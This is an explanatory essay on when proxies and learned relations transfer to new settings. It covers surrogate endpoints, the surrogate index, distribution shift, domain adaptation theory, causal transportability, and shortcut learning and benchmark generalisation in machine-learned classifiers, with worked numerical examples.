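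Even for cholesterol, which has much better evidence behind it, validation depends on the type of drug. Statins lower LDL cholesterol, but they also reduce inflammation and stabilise the fatty deposits in arteries. If those effects save some lives, a relation that researchers fit to statin trials overstates the benefit of lowering cholesterol. It would then overestimate how many lives a new drug would save if it only lowered cholesterol.

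Bujkiewicz and colleagues therefore want evidence specific to the population and type of treatment, and a thorough justification for using evidence from elsewhere. This standard is hardest to meet for the first drug of a new class, because there are no earlier trials of similar drugs. They also cite recent studies showing that most surrogates used in FDA approvals lacked high-level evidence of validity.

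### Forecasting nine years from eighteen months

Economists have a similar problem with slow outcomes such as lifetime earnings. They rarely have dozens of trials of similar programmes, but they do have large observational datasets that follow people for years. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine such data with a short experiment.

The method starts with the long-term data. For people with early outcomes $S$ and background characteristics $X$, it estimates the average long-term outcome:

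$$\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\, X = x\,]$$

This prediction is the surrogate index. The researchers then calculate it for everyone in the experiment, where they know $S$ and $X$ but not yet $Y$. If chance decided who received the treatment, its estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index:

$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{\mu}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{\mu}_{\text{control}}$$

For example, suppose that in an experiment, smaller classes raise mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by two. In older school records, an extra point in mathematics is associated with a 0.3-percentage-point higher chance of graduating, and an extra point in reading with a 0.4-percentage-point higher chance. The predicted increase in the graduation rate is therefore $4 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.4 = 2$ percentage points.

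Apart from a sound experiment, the method needs two assumptions. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition, now for a whole set of early outcomes. It would fail in the school example if smaller classes also taught children to persevere, which helps them graduate but doesn't show up in their scores. Comparability requires that people with the same early outcomes and background have the same long-term outcomes in both datasets. (This is a special case of carrying a relation from one population to another.)

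Using several surrogates makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. Clicks predict purchases well as long as the advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. Using the time visitors spend on the website as a second surrogate would reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake tend to leave quickly.

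Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, the experiment had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. They set this result aside and tried to predict it from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments. They estimated the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there.

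The table compares the forecasts with the average effect up to the same date, in percentage points.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Forecast for nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's average effect over the first six quarters was almost twice the nine-year effect, because its benefits faded. The index accounted for this and came within 0.3 points of the nine-year effect, seven and a half years early. It also forecast an earnings gain of $239 a quarter, close to the actual gain of $249.

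The employment test was a little easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes six quarters that the researchers had already seen. These contribute about two of the 6.4 points. For the remaining 30 quarters, the forecast works out to 5.0 points and the actual effect to 5.3, so the index still predicted those quarters well.

An analyst still waiting for the nine-year results would have struggled to know that six quarters of data were enough. With three quarters, the forecast was a third too low. Athey and colleagues could check surrogacy only because they already had the full results for Riverside. Among people with the same background and first-quarter outcomes, those in the programme later had an employment rate 5.2 points higher, so surrogacy clearly failed with one quarter of data. With six quarters, the gap was only 0.4 points, which is well within chance.

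The comparability assumption failed its test even with six quarters of data. The average employment rate in Riverside was 1.1 percentage points lower than among similar people in the other three places, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The forecast may still have been accurate because a difference that affects everyone in Riverside equally cancels out when we subtract the control group from the treated group. In the same way, a biased test can still rank children within one country. A difference in how strongly early employment predicts later employment wouldn't cancel out, and the comparability test wasn't designed to detect one.

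Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were compatible with any effect on employment from −18.6 to 12.4 points. Without the comparability assumption, the range was −7.6 to 19.4. The estimate therefore depended mostly on these assumptions, and the good result in Riverside supports them only for programmes of this kind. Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so later researchers can start from one that worked for a similar programme.

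### Nine more trials

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data*, tested the index on nine long-running randomised trials in development economics, comparing its forecast for each trial with the long-term effect later measured. The forecasts tended to be too low, whichever statistical method they used to build the index. They couldn't tell whether the error grows with the length of the forecast.

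The forecasts were also more precise, with standard errors that averaged 52% of those from the long-term results. Precision can compensate for some bias. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, so at that average an index beats the long-term result if its bias is less than

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.52^2} \approx 0.85$$

of the long-term result's standard error. For a small trial with noisy outcomes, a somewhat biased forecast might be the better guess. But averaging many such forecasts removes only the noise. A charity that compared dozens of programmes this way would keep underestimating programmes whose benefits take longer to appear, if those are the benefits that the early outcomes miss.

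Hidden traits that raise both early and late outcomes would normally make forecasts too high. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* warns of this bias in online services. The low forecasts in these nine trials suggest that benefits that bypassed the surrogates outweighed this bias. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes such effects as common in practice. The method in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses hidden traits but still requires that the treatment have no direct effect on the target.

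### How far can surrogacy fail?

Fan and colleagues keep the comparability assumption and calculate how the estimate changes as surrogacy fails by different amounts. Consider four households with identical early outcomes, two of which received help. We know from the long-term data that households like these end up with assets of \$100, \$200, \$300 and \$400, but not which of them received help. Under surrogacy, help makes no further difference among such households, so both pairs average \$250. In the most favourable case, the pair that received help ends up with \$300 and \$400, averaging \$200 more than the other pair. In the least favourable case, it averages \$200 less.

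The example also shows why Fan and colleagues dispute Athey and colleagues' result that, without surrogacy, no effect can be ruled out if the outcome has no upper or lower limit. Given comparability, we know how the long-term outcomes of similar households are spread out, and that spread limits how different the two groups can be. Their objection looks right, although the limits may be too wide to be much use.

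Researchers tested the method on a programme in Pakistan that gave productive assets to 446 randomly chosen poor households, with 408 others as controls. The surrogates were five measures of welfare after two years, including food security and consumption, and the target was the value of household assets after three. To imitate the usual situation, in which no single dataset records both the treatment and the long-term outcome, they split the households at random and deleted the long-term outcome from one half and the treatment from the other. In the worst cases, the effect on asset value could be anywhere from −\$131.80 to \$148.80.

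Between these extremes, they measured the failure of surrogacy with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. Here tau is the strength of the association between treatment and long-term assets among households with the same surrogates, and it is 0 when surrogacy holds. When tau was 0, the estimated effect wasn't distinguishable from zero. It became statistically significant once tau passed about 0.032, which is a very weak association. Such a small failure of surrogacy was enough because the estimate was already close to the border of significance, not because the effect changed enormously. In one of their simulations, where the effect under surrogacy was large and positive, tau had to fall to about −0.55 before the effect changed sign.

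We can often at least guess the sign of tau. If the effects of smaller classes that test scores miss can only help children, tau can't be negative, and Fan and colleagues prove that the ordinary surrogate index then gives a lower bound on the effect. That fits the low forecasts in the nine development trials. We can't make this assumption for a drug that might have unknown side effects.

A long experiment can replace some of these guesses with data. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that one or a few are enough to check how well an existing index forecasts, and that companies often find this worth the cost. Building an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. The six-quarter index in Riverside used three outcomes per quarter, so it would have needed at least 18. *Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) combines an index with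 the medical approach of comparing effects across trials, and applies this to COVID-19. COVID-19 vaccines are an unusually favourable case, because many teams tested similar products against the same target in a short time.

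## What can statistics guarantee about a relation learned elsewhere?

The surrogate index depended on the comparability assumption, and every method for applying a learned relation in a new domain needs a similar assumption. Usually, researchers have measured both the features and the target in the old domain, but only the features in the new one.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

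Let $X$ be the features and $Y$ the target. We can split their joint distribution in two ways:

$$P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Statisticians name a distribution shift after the part that changes:

- In covariate shift, the mix of features $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ doesn't. A school might take in more eleven-year-olds, while children of any given age read as well as before.
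- In label shift, the frequency of the target $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X \mid Y)$ doesn't. More people have flu in January than in July, but flu causes the same symptoms.
- In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. A British child's height seems to have become a weaker guide to test scores between the 1958 and 2001 cohorts.

Label shift can make an accurate test misleading. Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a condition (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who don't (its specificity). If a share $\pi$ of the people tested have the condition, the chance that someone with a positive result has it is

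$$P(\text{condition} \mid +) = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1 - \pi)}$$

If a specialist clinic tests 10,000 patients and half have the condition, the test is positive for 4,500 of the 5,000 who have it and 500 of the 5,000 who don't, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. If a health service screens 10,000 members of the public and only 1% have the condition, the test is positive for 90 of the 100 who have it and 990 of the 9,900 who don't. A positive result is then right about 8% of the time, although the test's error rates are the same as in the clinic.

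The definitions overlap here, because the chance of having the condition given a positive result has changed too. But label shift changes that chance in a way we can calculate. In the screening programme 10.8% of people test positive, and if sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, the share with the condition must be

$$\pi = \frac{0.108 - 0.1}{0.9 - 0.1} = 0.01$$

So the health service could learn that the condition is rare without diagnosing anyone. But the calculation is sensitive to error in the specificity. If the specificity were 89% among the public, 11.8% would test positive and the same formula would give 2.2%, more than twice the true figure.

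In the clinic, 90% of patients with a positive result and 10% of those with a negative one had the condition. Under covariate shift, those proportions would also hold among the public, so the same 10.8% rate of positive results would mean that 18.6% of people have the condition. The test results fit both 1% and 18.6%, so choosing between them requires knowing how the condition and the result are connected. Label shift is more plausible here because the condition causes the test result. Covariate shift is more plausible when the features cause the target, as when children read better because they are older.

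### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, we can estimate how well a measure will work in the new domain by giving old cases different weights. Imagine software that listens to a child read and judges whether the child understood the passage. Let $L$ be 1 when the software is wrong and 0 when it is right. The average error in the new domain is

$$E_{\text{new}}[L] = \sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x)\,E[L \mid x] = \sum_x P_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}\,E[L \mid x] = E_{\text{old}}[\,w(X)\,L\,]$$

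where the weight $w(x) = P_{\text{new}}(x)/P_{\text{old}}(x)$ measures how much more common a kind of case is in the new domain. Covariate shift lets us use the same $E[L \mid x]$ in both domains.

Suppose the software is wrong about 10% of eight-year-olds and 30% of eleven-year-olds. In the old school 90% of the children are eight and the rest are eleven, so the average error is 12%. The new school has equal numbers of each. We therefore weight the old school's eight-year-olds by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and its eleven-year-olds by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error is 20%, which is the software's error rate in the new school, and all we needed to know about that school was its pupils' ages.

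Large weights make the estimate noisy, because a few children then count for a great deal. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, data on 1,000 children from the old school provide about as much information as data on 360 from the new one. If only ten of the 1,000 had been eleven years old, the full sample would provide about as much information as data on 40 children from the new school.

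If the old school had no eleven-year-olds, their weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, which is undefined. We could use the old data to estimate the eight-year-olds' contribution to the new school's error, which is five percentage points, but not the eleven-year-olds' contribution. The overall error could then be anything from 5% to 55%, and adding more eight-year-olds to the study wouldn't narrow this range. The same problem always arises when we extend a relation to a new kind of case. For example, we couldn't learn how the software would judge a child reading braille by reweighting data from sighted children.

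In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe software that Meta uses to check proxies. It tests for this problem before applying weights. When the gap between the labelled cases and the population is too severe, they recommend collecting labels for the missing cases or restricting the conclusion to the people the data cover. In one of their case studies, a scam classifier, weighting couldn't fully correct the gap.

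### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain, without assuming covariate shift. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules that the learner can choose from, such as all the ways of scoring a review by adding up points for its words. For any rule $h$ in the set,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\text{old}, \text{new}) + \lambda$$

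The term $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ is the rule's error rate in the old domain, which we can measure. The distance between the domains depends on how often two rules give different answers:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d = \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| P_{\text{old}}(h \ne h') - P_{\text{new}}(h \ne h') \right|$$

It is small if every pair of rules disagrees about equally often in both domains. Estimating it requires only the features. (With limited samples the bound also needs a margin for chance, which shrinks as the number of cases grows.)

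The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve in the two domains:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left[ \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \right]$$

The proof compares our rule with this best joint rule. Suppose our rule is wrong on 5% of old cases, and the best joint rule is wrong on 1% of old cases and 2% of new ones, so $\lambda$ is 3%. The two rules disagree on at most 6% of old cases, because at least one is wrong wherever they differ. If half the distance is 4%, they disagree on at most 10% of new cases. The best joint rule is wrong on 2% of new cases, so ours is wrong on at most 12%, which is the sum of 5%, 4% and 3%.

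Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the new domain. They estimated the distance between domains by training a classifier to tell clothing reviews from reviews of other products. Classifiers trained on more distant domains made more errors on clothing reviews. But for books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed for error rates worse than a coin toss. The bound was more useful for comparing possible sources of data than for predicting the error.

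We can't estimate $\lambda$ without labels from the new domain, because it depends on how often the best joint rule is wrong there. For example, "quiet" is praise for a dishwasher but usually a complaint about a loudspeaker. If every review said only "quiet", always as praise for dishwashers and always as a complaint about loudspeakers, any rule would be wrong in one of the two domains. $\lambda$ would then be 1, even though the distance between the domains would be zero because the reviews are identical. Ben-David and colleagues treated $\lambda$ as negligible for their Amazon reviews because most praise means the same thing whatever the product, which is a reasonable assumption but relies on knowing English.

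They also point out that anyone with enough labels to estimate $\lambda$ accurately wouldn't need to borrow a classifier from elsewhere. A smaller number of labels can still help when combined with the old data. In an illustration based roughly on the review data, their formula gives the old domain no weight once the new one has about 3,130 labelled cases, however much old data there is.

### Why a better algorithm can't remove the assumptions

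The bound guarantees a low error only if both the distance and $\lambda$ are small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that neither a better algorithm nor the assumption of covariate shift removes the need for either condition.

Their examples use simple cut-off rules, which we can illustrate with an age limit for a drug. Suppose a trial covers ages 0 to 100 evenly, and the drug helps everyone except people between 70 and 90. A doctor wants to prescribe it to everyone below a single age. The best cut-off is 70, which is wrong only for the 10% of patients over 90. In a nursing home where everyone is over 90, that cut-off is wrong for every resident. Importance weighting would count only the trial patients over 90, so it would move the cut-off to 100, which is right for every resident.

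But the drug might not help anyone in this nursing home, perhaps because the residents all take another medicine that blocks it. Then the original rule would be right for all of them and the weighted rule wrong. The doctor has the same trial results and the same list of ages in both cases, so no analysis of them could show which rule to use. The best joint rule has a combined error of 20% in the first case and 10% in the second, and narrower age bands would make both errors as small as we like. The difficulty comes from the distance between a general population and a nursing home.

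The nursing home with the blocking medicine violates covariate shift, but assuming covariate shift wouldn't have helped. Suppose the doctor records ages in days, and all the trial patients over 90 happen to have lived an odd number of days and all the residents an even number. No resident is exactly the same age as anyone in the trial. Covariate shift concerns only people with identical features, so it holds whatever the drug does to the residents.

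The same trick shows that a small distance isn't enough without a small $\lambda$. Suppose the trial patients and the new patients cover the same range of ages, but their ages in days are again odd in the trial and even in the new domain. The drug helped nobody in the trial. Among the new patients it might help everyone or no one, and the data are the same either way. If an algorithm prescribes the drug to 30% of the new patients, it is wrong about 70% of the new patients if the drug helps everyone and 30% if it helps no one. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so in at least one of these cases the algorithm is wrong about at least half of the new patients.

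We rule out the possibility that a drug works only on people who have lived an even number of days by assuming that people of nearly the same age respond alike. That assumption is sensible but goes beyond what the trial showed. The example resembles Goodman's "grue", with ages in place of dates. The theorems concern the worst case and do not establish how often real domains come close to it.

The problem is easier when the domains overlap, because importance weighting then works with enough data. But *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible cases grows. In some settings, most of that data can be unlabelled cases from the new domain, which are often much cheaper to collect.

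### Recomputing a causal effect

So far the aim has been to predict a target from its features, but a doctor or a government usually wants to know what a treatment would do in a new place where nobody has run an experiment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect transportable if we can calculate it from experiments in the old population and ordinary observations in the new one.

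The method begins with a causal diagram, in which an arrow means one variable directly affects another. A marker, $S$, is then added, pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means claiming that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has a marker, the populations may have nothing in common, and the experiment contributes nothing.

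In their first example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and New Yorkers are older on average. The marker points only to age:

$$S \rightarrow \text{age} \rightarrow \text{outcome} \leftarrow \text{treatment}$$

Write $do(x)$ for giving everyone treatment $x$, $z$ for age, and an asterisk for New York. The effect there follows from

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

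Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in people under 50 and by 30 points in older people. If older people make up 30% of Los Angeles, the average effect there is 16 points. If they make up 60% of New York, the average effect there is 22 points. This calculation is importance weighting applied to a causal effect. It is valid because the diagram has no marker on the outcome, which means that people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

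The same calculation can go wrong when researchers use a proxy for age. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, researchers know how well people speak the language but not how old they are. Language skill improves with age and has no effect on recovery. Suppose each city has equal numbers of younger and older people, so the true effect is 20 points in both. In Los Angeles, 20% of younger and 80% of older people are fluent. People in New York learn sooner, so 60% of younger and 80% of older people are fluent.

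In the Los Angeles trial, fluent people gain 26 points on average and the others gain 14, because most of the fluent people are older. Reweighting these figures to New York, where 70% of people are fluent, gives 22.4 points, but the correct effect is still 20, because the cities differ in how language relates to age, not in age itself. If New Yorkers were fluent more often because they were older, 20 would be wrong. Data on fluency, treatment and recovery can't distinguish these explanations.

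Variables that the treatment itself affects need different weights. Suppose that in a trial, patients on a drug have a 2% risk of a heart attack if their cholesterol is low and a 6% risk if it is high. The drug brings cholesterol down to the low range in 80% of trial patients but in only 50% of patients who take it in a new population. The risk on the drug is then 4% in the new population, compared with 2.8% in the trial. The weights come from the cholesterol of patients who take the drug, not of the whole population:

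$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid x)$$

This requires that the populations differ only in how cholesterol responds to the drug, and that no hidden factor affects both cholesterol and who takes the drug.

Sometimes no calculation can carry a result from one population to another. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, diagram a case where the populations differ in a variable $z$, and an unmeasured factor affects both $z$ and the outcome. For example, $z$ could be exercise and the unmeasured factor general health. Suppose half the patients in a Los Angeles trial exercise, and they gain 30 points from a treatment while the others gain 10. In New York, 80% exercise because the city is easier to walk around.

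If exercise itself makes the treatment work better, the effect in New York is 26 points. If healthy people both exercise more and respond better, and New Yorkers are no healthier, the effect is still 20. The Los Angeles trial would look the same in both cases. Records of New Yorkers who chose the treatment can't show which is true if their reasons for choosing it also affected their recovery. A larger trial in Los Angeles wouldn't help either, but a trial in New York would, and measuring general health might.

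For any diagram, a known procedure either finds a formula for the effect or proves that none exists. This shows which measurements are worth collecting, but the procedure assumes the diagram is correct. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A diagram at least makes the assumptions public, so a colleague who thinks general health matters can ask why the diagram omits it.

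### Allowing for a proxy's past errors

Companies that run many experiments can sometimes avoid specifying what has changed. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, compare a proxy's estimates with the true results in past domains, and use the errors to widen the confidence interval in the next one. If the past errors average $\rho$ and vary with standard deviation $\gamma$, a new proxy estimate $\hat\theta^*$ with standard error $\sigma$ gives the 95% interval

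$$\hat\theta^* - \rho \pm 1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \gamma^2}$$

Suppose a proxy has overestimated the target by two points on average, with a standard deviation of three ($\gamma$), and now gives an estimate of 20 with a standard error of one ($\sigma$). The usual interval would be about 18 to 22. The adjusted interval would be about 12 to 24, and adding people to the new experiment would barely narrow it, because more proxy data reduces $\sigma$ but not $\gamma$.

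This method allows the proxy to be wrong in the new domain, but it assumes that the error there comes from the same distribution as the past errors. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that if the error can vary arbitrarily between domains, the usual guarantee for a confidence interval may be impossible to achieve. Every guarantee about a new domain requires something to stay fixed, such as a test's sensitivity, the response of people of a given age, or the spread of a proxy's errors.

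## How well do machine-learned classifiers and concepts hold up in new settings?

People who train a classifier usually can't say what has to stay the same for it to keep working, because they didn't choose the features it relies on. A classifier assigns inputs, such as photographs, to categories. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples, and the classifier can come to rely on any feature that helps predict those labels.

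### Cows and grass

Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier can find cows fairly well by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reports that such classifiers fail on a cow standing on a beach, and may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The paper calls this kind of rule a shortcut, meaning one that works on new examples from the same source as the training data but fails on examples from elsewhere.

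Classifiers can fail in new settings because they rely on shortcuts. One classifier detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and used how common pneumonia was at that hospital to guess who had it.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the shapes in the same positions, but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. At least three rules fit the training pictures: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Most people would go by shape, but the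 other two rules fit the training pictures equally well, just as "green" and "grue" both fit the known emeralds.

During training, a shortcut feature sometimes predicts the label better than a feature that holds up in new settings. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated cases in which shape predicted the correct label about 85% of the time and colour matched it 98% of the time. Ordinary training produced a classifier that was almost 99% accurate on the training cases. When colour instead mismatched the label 98% of the time, the classifier's accuracy fell to 14%, while a rule that used only shape stayed near 85%. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that training can also produce classifiers that rely on a misleading feature in easy tasks, where one would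 expect them to learn the right one.

Recent classifiers still rely on misleading cues. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) trained a text classifier on data that contained a misleading cue. The classifier was right on 87.0% of test cases when the cue agreed with the label, 75.9% when there was no cue and 57.4% when the cue contradicted the label. The average of the three is 73%, only slightly below the accuracy without the cue, which obscures the drop when the cue contradicts the label. *SpurAudio* (2026) found that sound classifiers lost accuracy as background noises became more misleading.

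Large models that handle both images and text have similar problems. *PragMatch* (2026) cites an experiment by Chi and colleagues in which such models answered questions about diagrams better than chance even without the diagrams. In *OODBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 86.7% of questions about ordinary images, but 74.9% and 58.9% of questions about two sets of unusual images, where guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.

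### Same test score, different model

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on a test from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary details of the training then determine which model we get. This problem differs from one in which every classifier trained on the same photographs learns to look for grass, because those classifiers would all fail on the beach.

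Their simplest example is an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the daily rate at which an infected person infects others, and $D$ the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost nobody is immune, the number of infected people grows at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

The early data determine only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. This is 0.1 a day both when $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$. But in the standard model of an epidemic, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. A forecaster who tested both versions on next week's cases would find them equally accurate.

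D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which classifiers would be most accurate on pixelated ones. Two of these classifiers typically disagreed on 25% of ordinary images and 51% of images showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

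Pixelation still mattered much more than the seed, lowering every classifier's score by more than 50 points. Underspecification explains why equally good models perform differently in a new domain, but not why they all get worse.

A model's test score in one population can be nearly useless for choosing a model to use in another. The same study built 1,000 formulas for predicting pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, so each formula could use different variants and still predict about equally well in a mostly British sample. Some formulas also predicted acceptably in other populations, but the rank correlation between a formula's performance on British people and its performance on others was only 0.135.

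### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers by testing them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested so many classifiers on the same images that the scores might have reflected those images instead of a general ability. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test of 10,000 photographs. They chose photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time, and followed the original labelling instructions.

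Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate classifier, for example, went from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed, and the new accuracy followed closely from the old:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

For each point that later classifiers gained on the old test, they gained slightly more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, the gain on the new test was about 1.7 points for each point on the old. If researchers had been exploiting quirks of the old images, later classifiers should have gained less on the new tests than on the old ones.

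Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were harder. They had asked at least ten workers whether each photograph showed the object in its label, and for the main test they tried to match the approval rates of the original images. When they instead chose the candidates that the most workers approved, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the old test.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found an error in this matching. Suppose 90% of workers would approve a clear image and 60% an unclear one. If ten workers see each image, exactly nine will approve a clear image 39% of the time and an unclear one 4% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of ImageNet's images are clear, because someone has already filtered them, but only 20% of the Flickr candidates are. Among images that exactly nine workers approved, about 1% of ImageNet's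 would be unclear, compared with 29% of the new ones. The new set would therefore be harder to classify, even though both sets would have the same approval rate.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, who approved 85.2% of the old images on average and 80.7% of the new ones. After correcting for the bias, only about 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so most of the drop came from how the new images had been selected.

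### Do gains still carry over?

Later researchers called the pattern in the ImageNet results "accuracy on the line". It suggests that improving a model's accuracy in the old domain should also improve its accuracy in new ones. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes the pattern as common in image and language benchmarks. It also notes that foundation models, which are trained on very broad data before being adapted to a task, lose less accuracy on new data than earlier networks did.

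Models trained on web data may do well on tests of new domains partly because, as *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out, their training data covers so many domains that it may include the ones in the test. A drawing of a cow is new to a classifier trained only on photographs, but the training data for a model trained on much of the web probably includes thousands of them.

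Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some kinds of case falls. Suppose a new test contains 90 cows on grass and 10 on beaches. Model A finds 80% of the cows on grass and 70% of those on beaches, or 79% overall. Model B relies more on grass, and finds 92% of the cows on grass and 20% of those on beaches, or about 85% overall. B is better in the old domain and on the new test as a whole, but much worse on beaches. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that accuracy on the line is often an artefact of combining such different cases. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports an example from the same work, in which some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

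This figure needs care because Salaudeen and colleagues searched for groups of cases where the usual pattern failed. We can often reverse the ranking of two models by leaving out the patients that only the better one got right. This is much harder to do for many models at once, and the researchers report that the cases they found shared recognisable features. Both points make it more likely that the models were using a real shortcut than that the result was an accident of the search.

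*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests of new domains never include the change that would expose a shortcut. For example, if cows stand on grass in both the old and the new photographs, a classifier that detects grass instead of cows will do well on both. Wrong training labels can also reverse the usual pattern, in which classifiers that do better in the old domain also do better in the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added wrong labels to a set of coloured digits. The usual pattern held when few labels were wrong, but with many wrong labels, the classifiers that did better in the old domain did worse in the new one. The usual pattern returned if training stopped before the classifiers had fitted the wrong labels.

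We might still hope that a model that does well in one new domain will do well in another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined this with two families of language models, OLMo2 and OPT. They measured accuracy on several new test sets at different points during fine-tuning, an extra round of training for a particular task. They then removed whatever accuracy in the old domain could explain, using the partial correlation

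$$r_{AB \cdot C} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AC}^2)(1 - r_{BC}^2)}}$$

If accuracies on two new test sets, $A$ and $B$, correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.9 with accuracy on the old test set, $C$, then their partial correlation controlling for $C$ is about −0.05. Once we know $C$, knowing $A$ barely helps us predict $B$. Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern, since the same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another.

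Rankings of language models are less stable than the ImageNet rankings were. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Zhang (2026) reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.52 between pairs of benchmarks, which means that two benchmarks disagree, on average, about the order of roughly a quarter of all model pairs. The rankings agreed much better when the researchers gave every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark before testing it. One number for each model and one for each benchmark were then enough to reproduce nearly the whole table of scores. This is consistent with the idea that a general ability may explain why reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models similarly.

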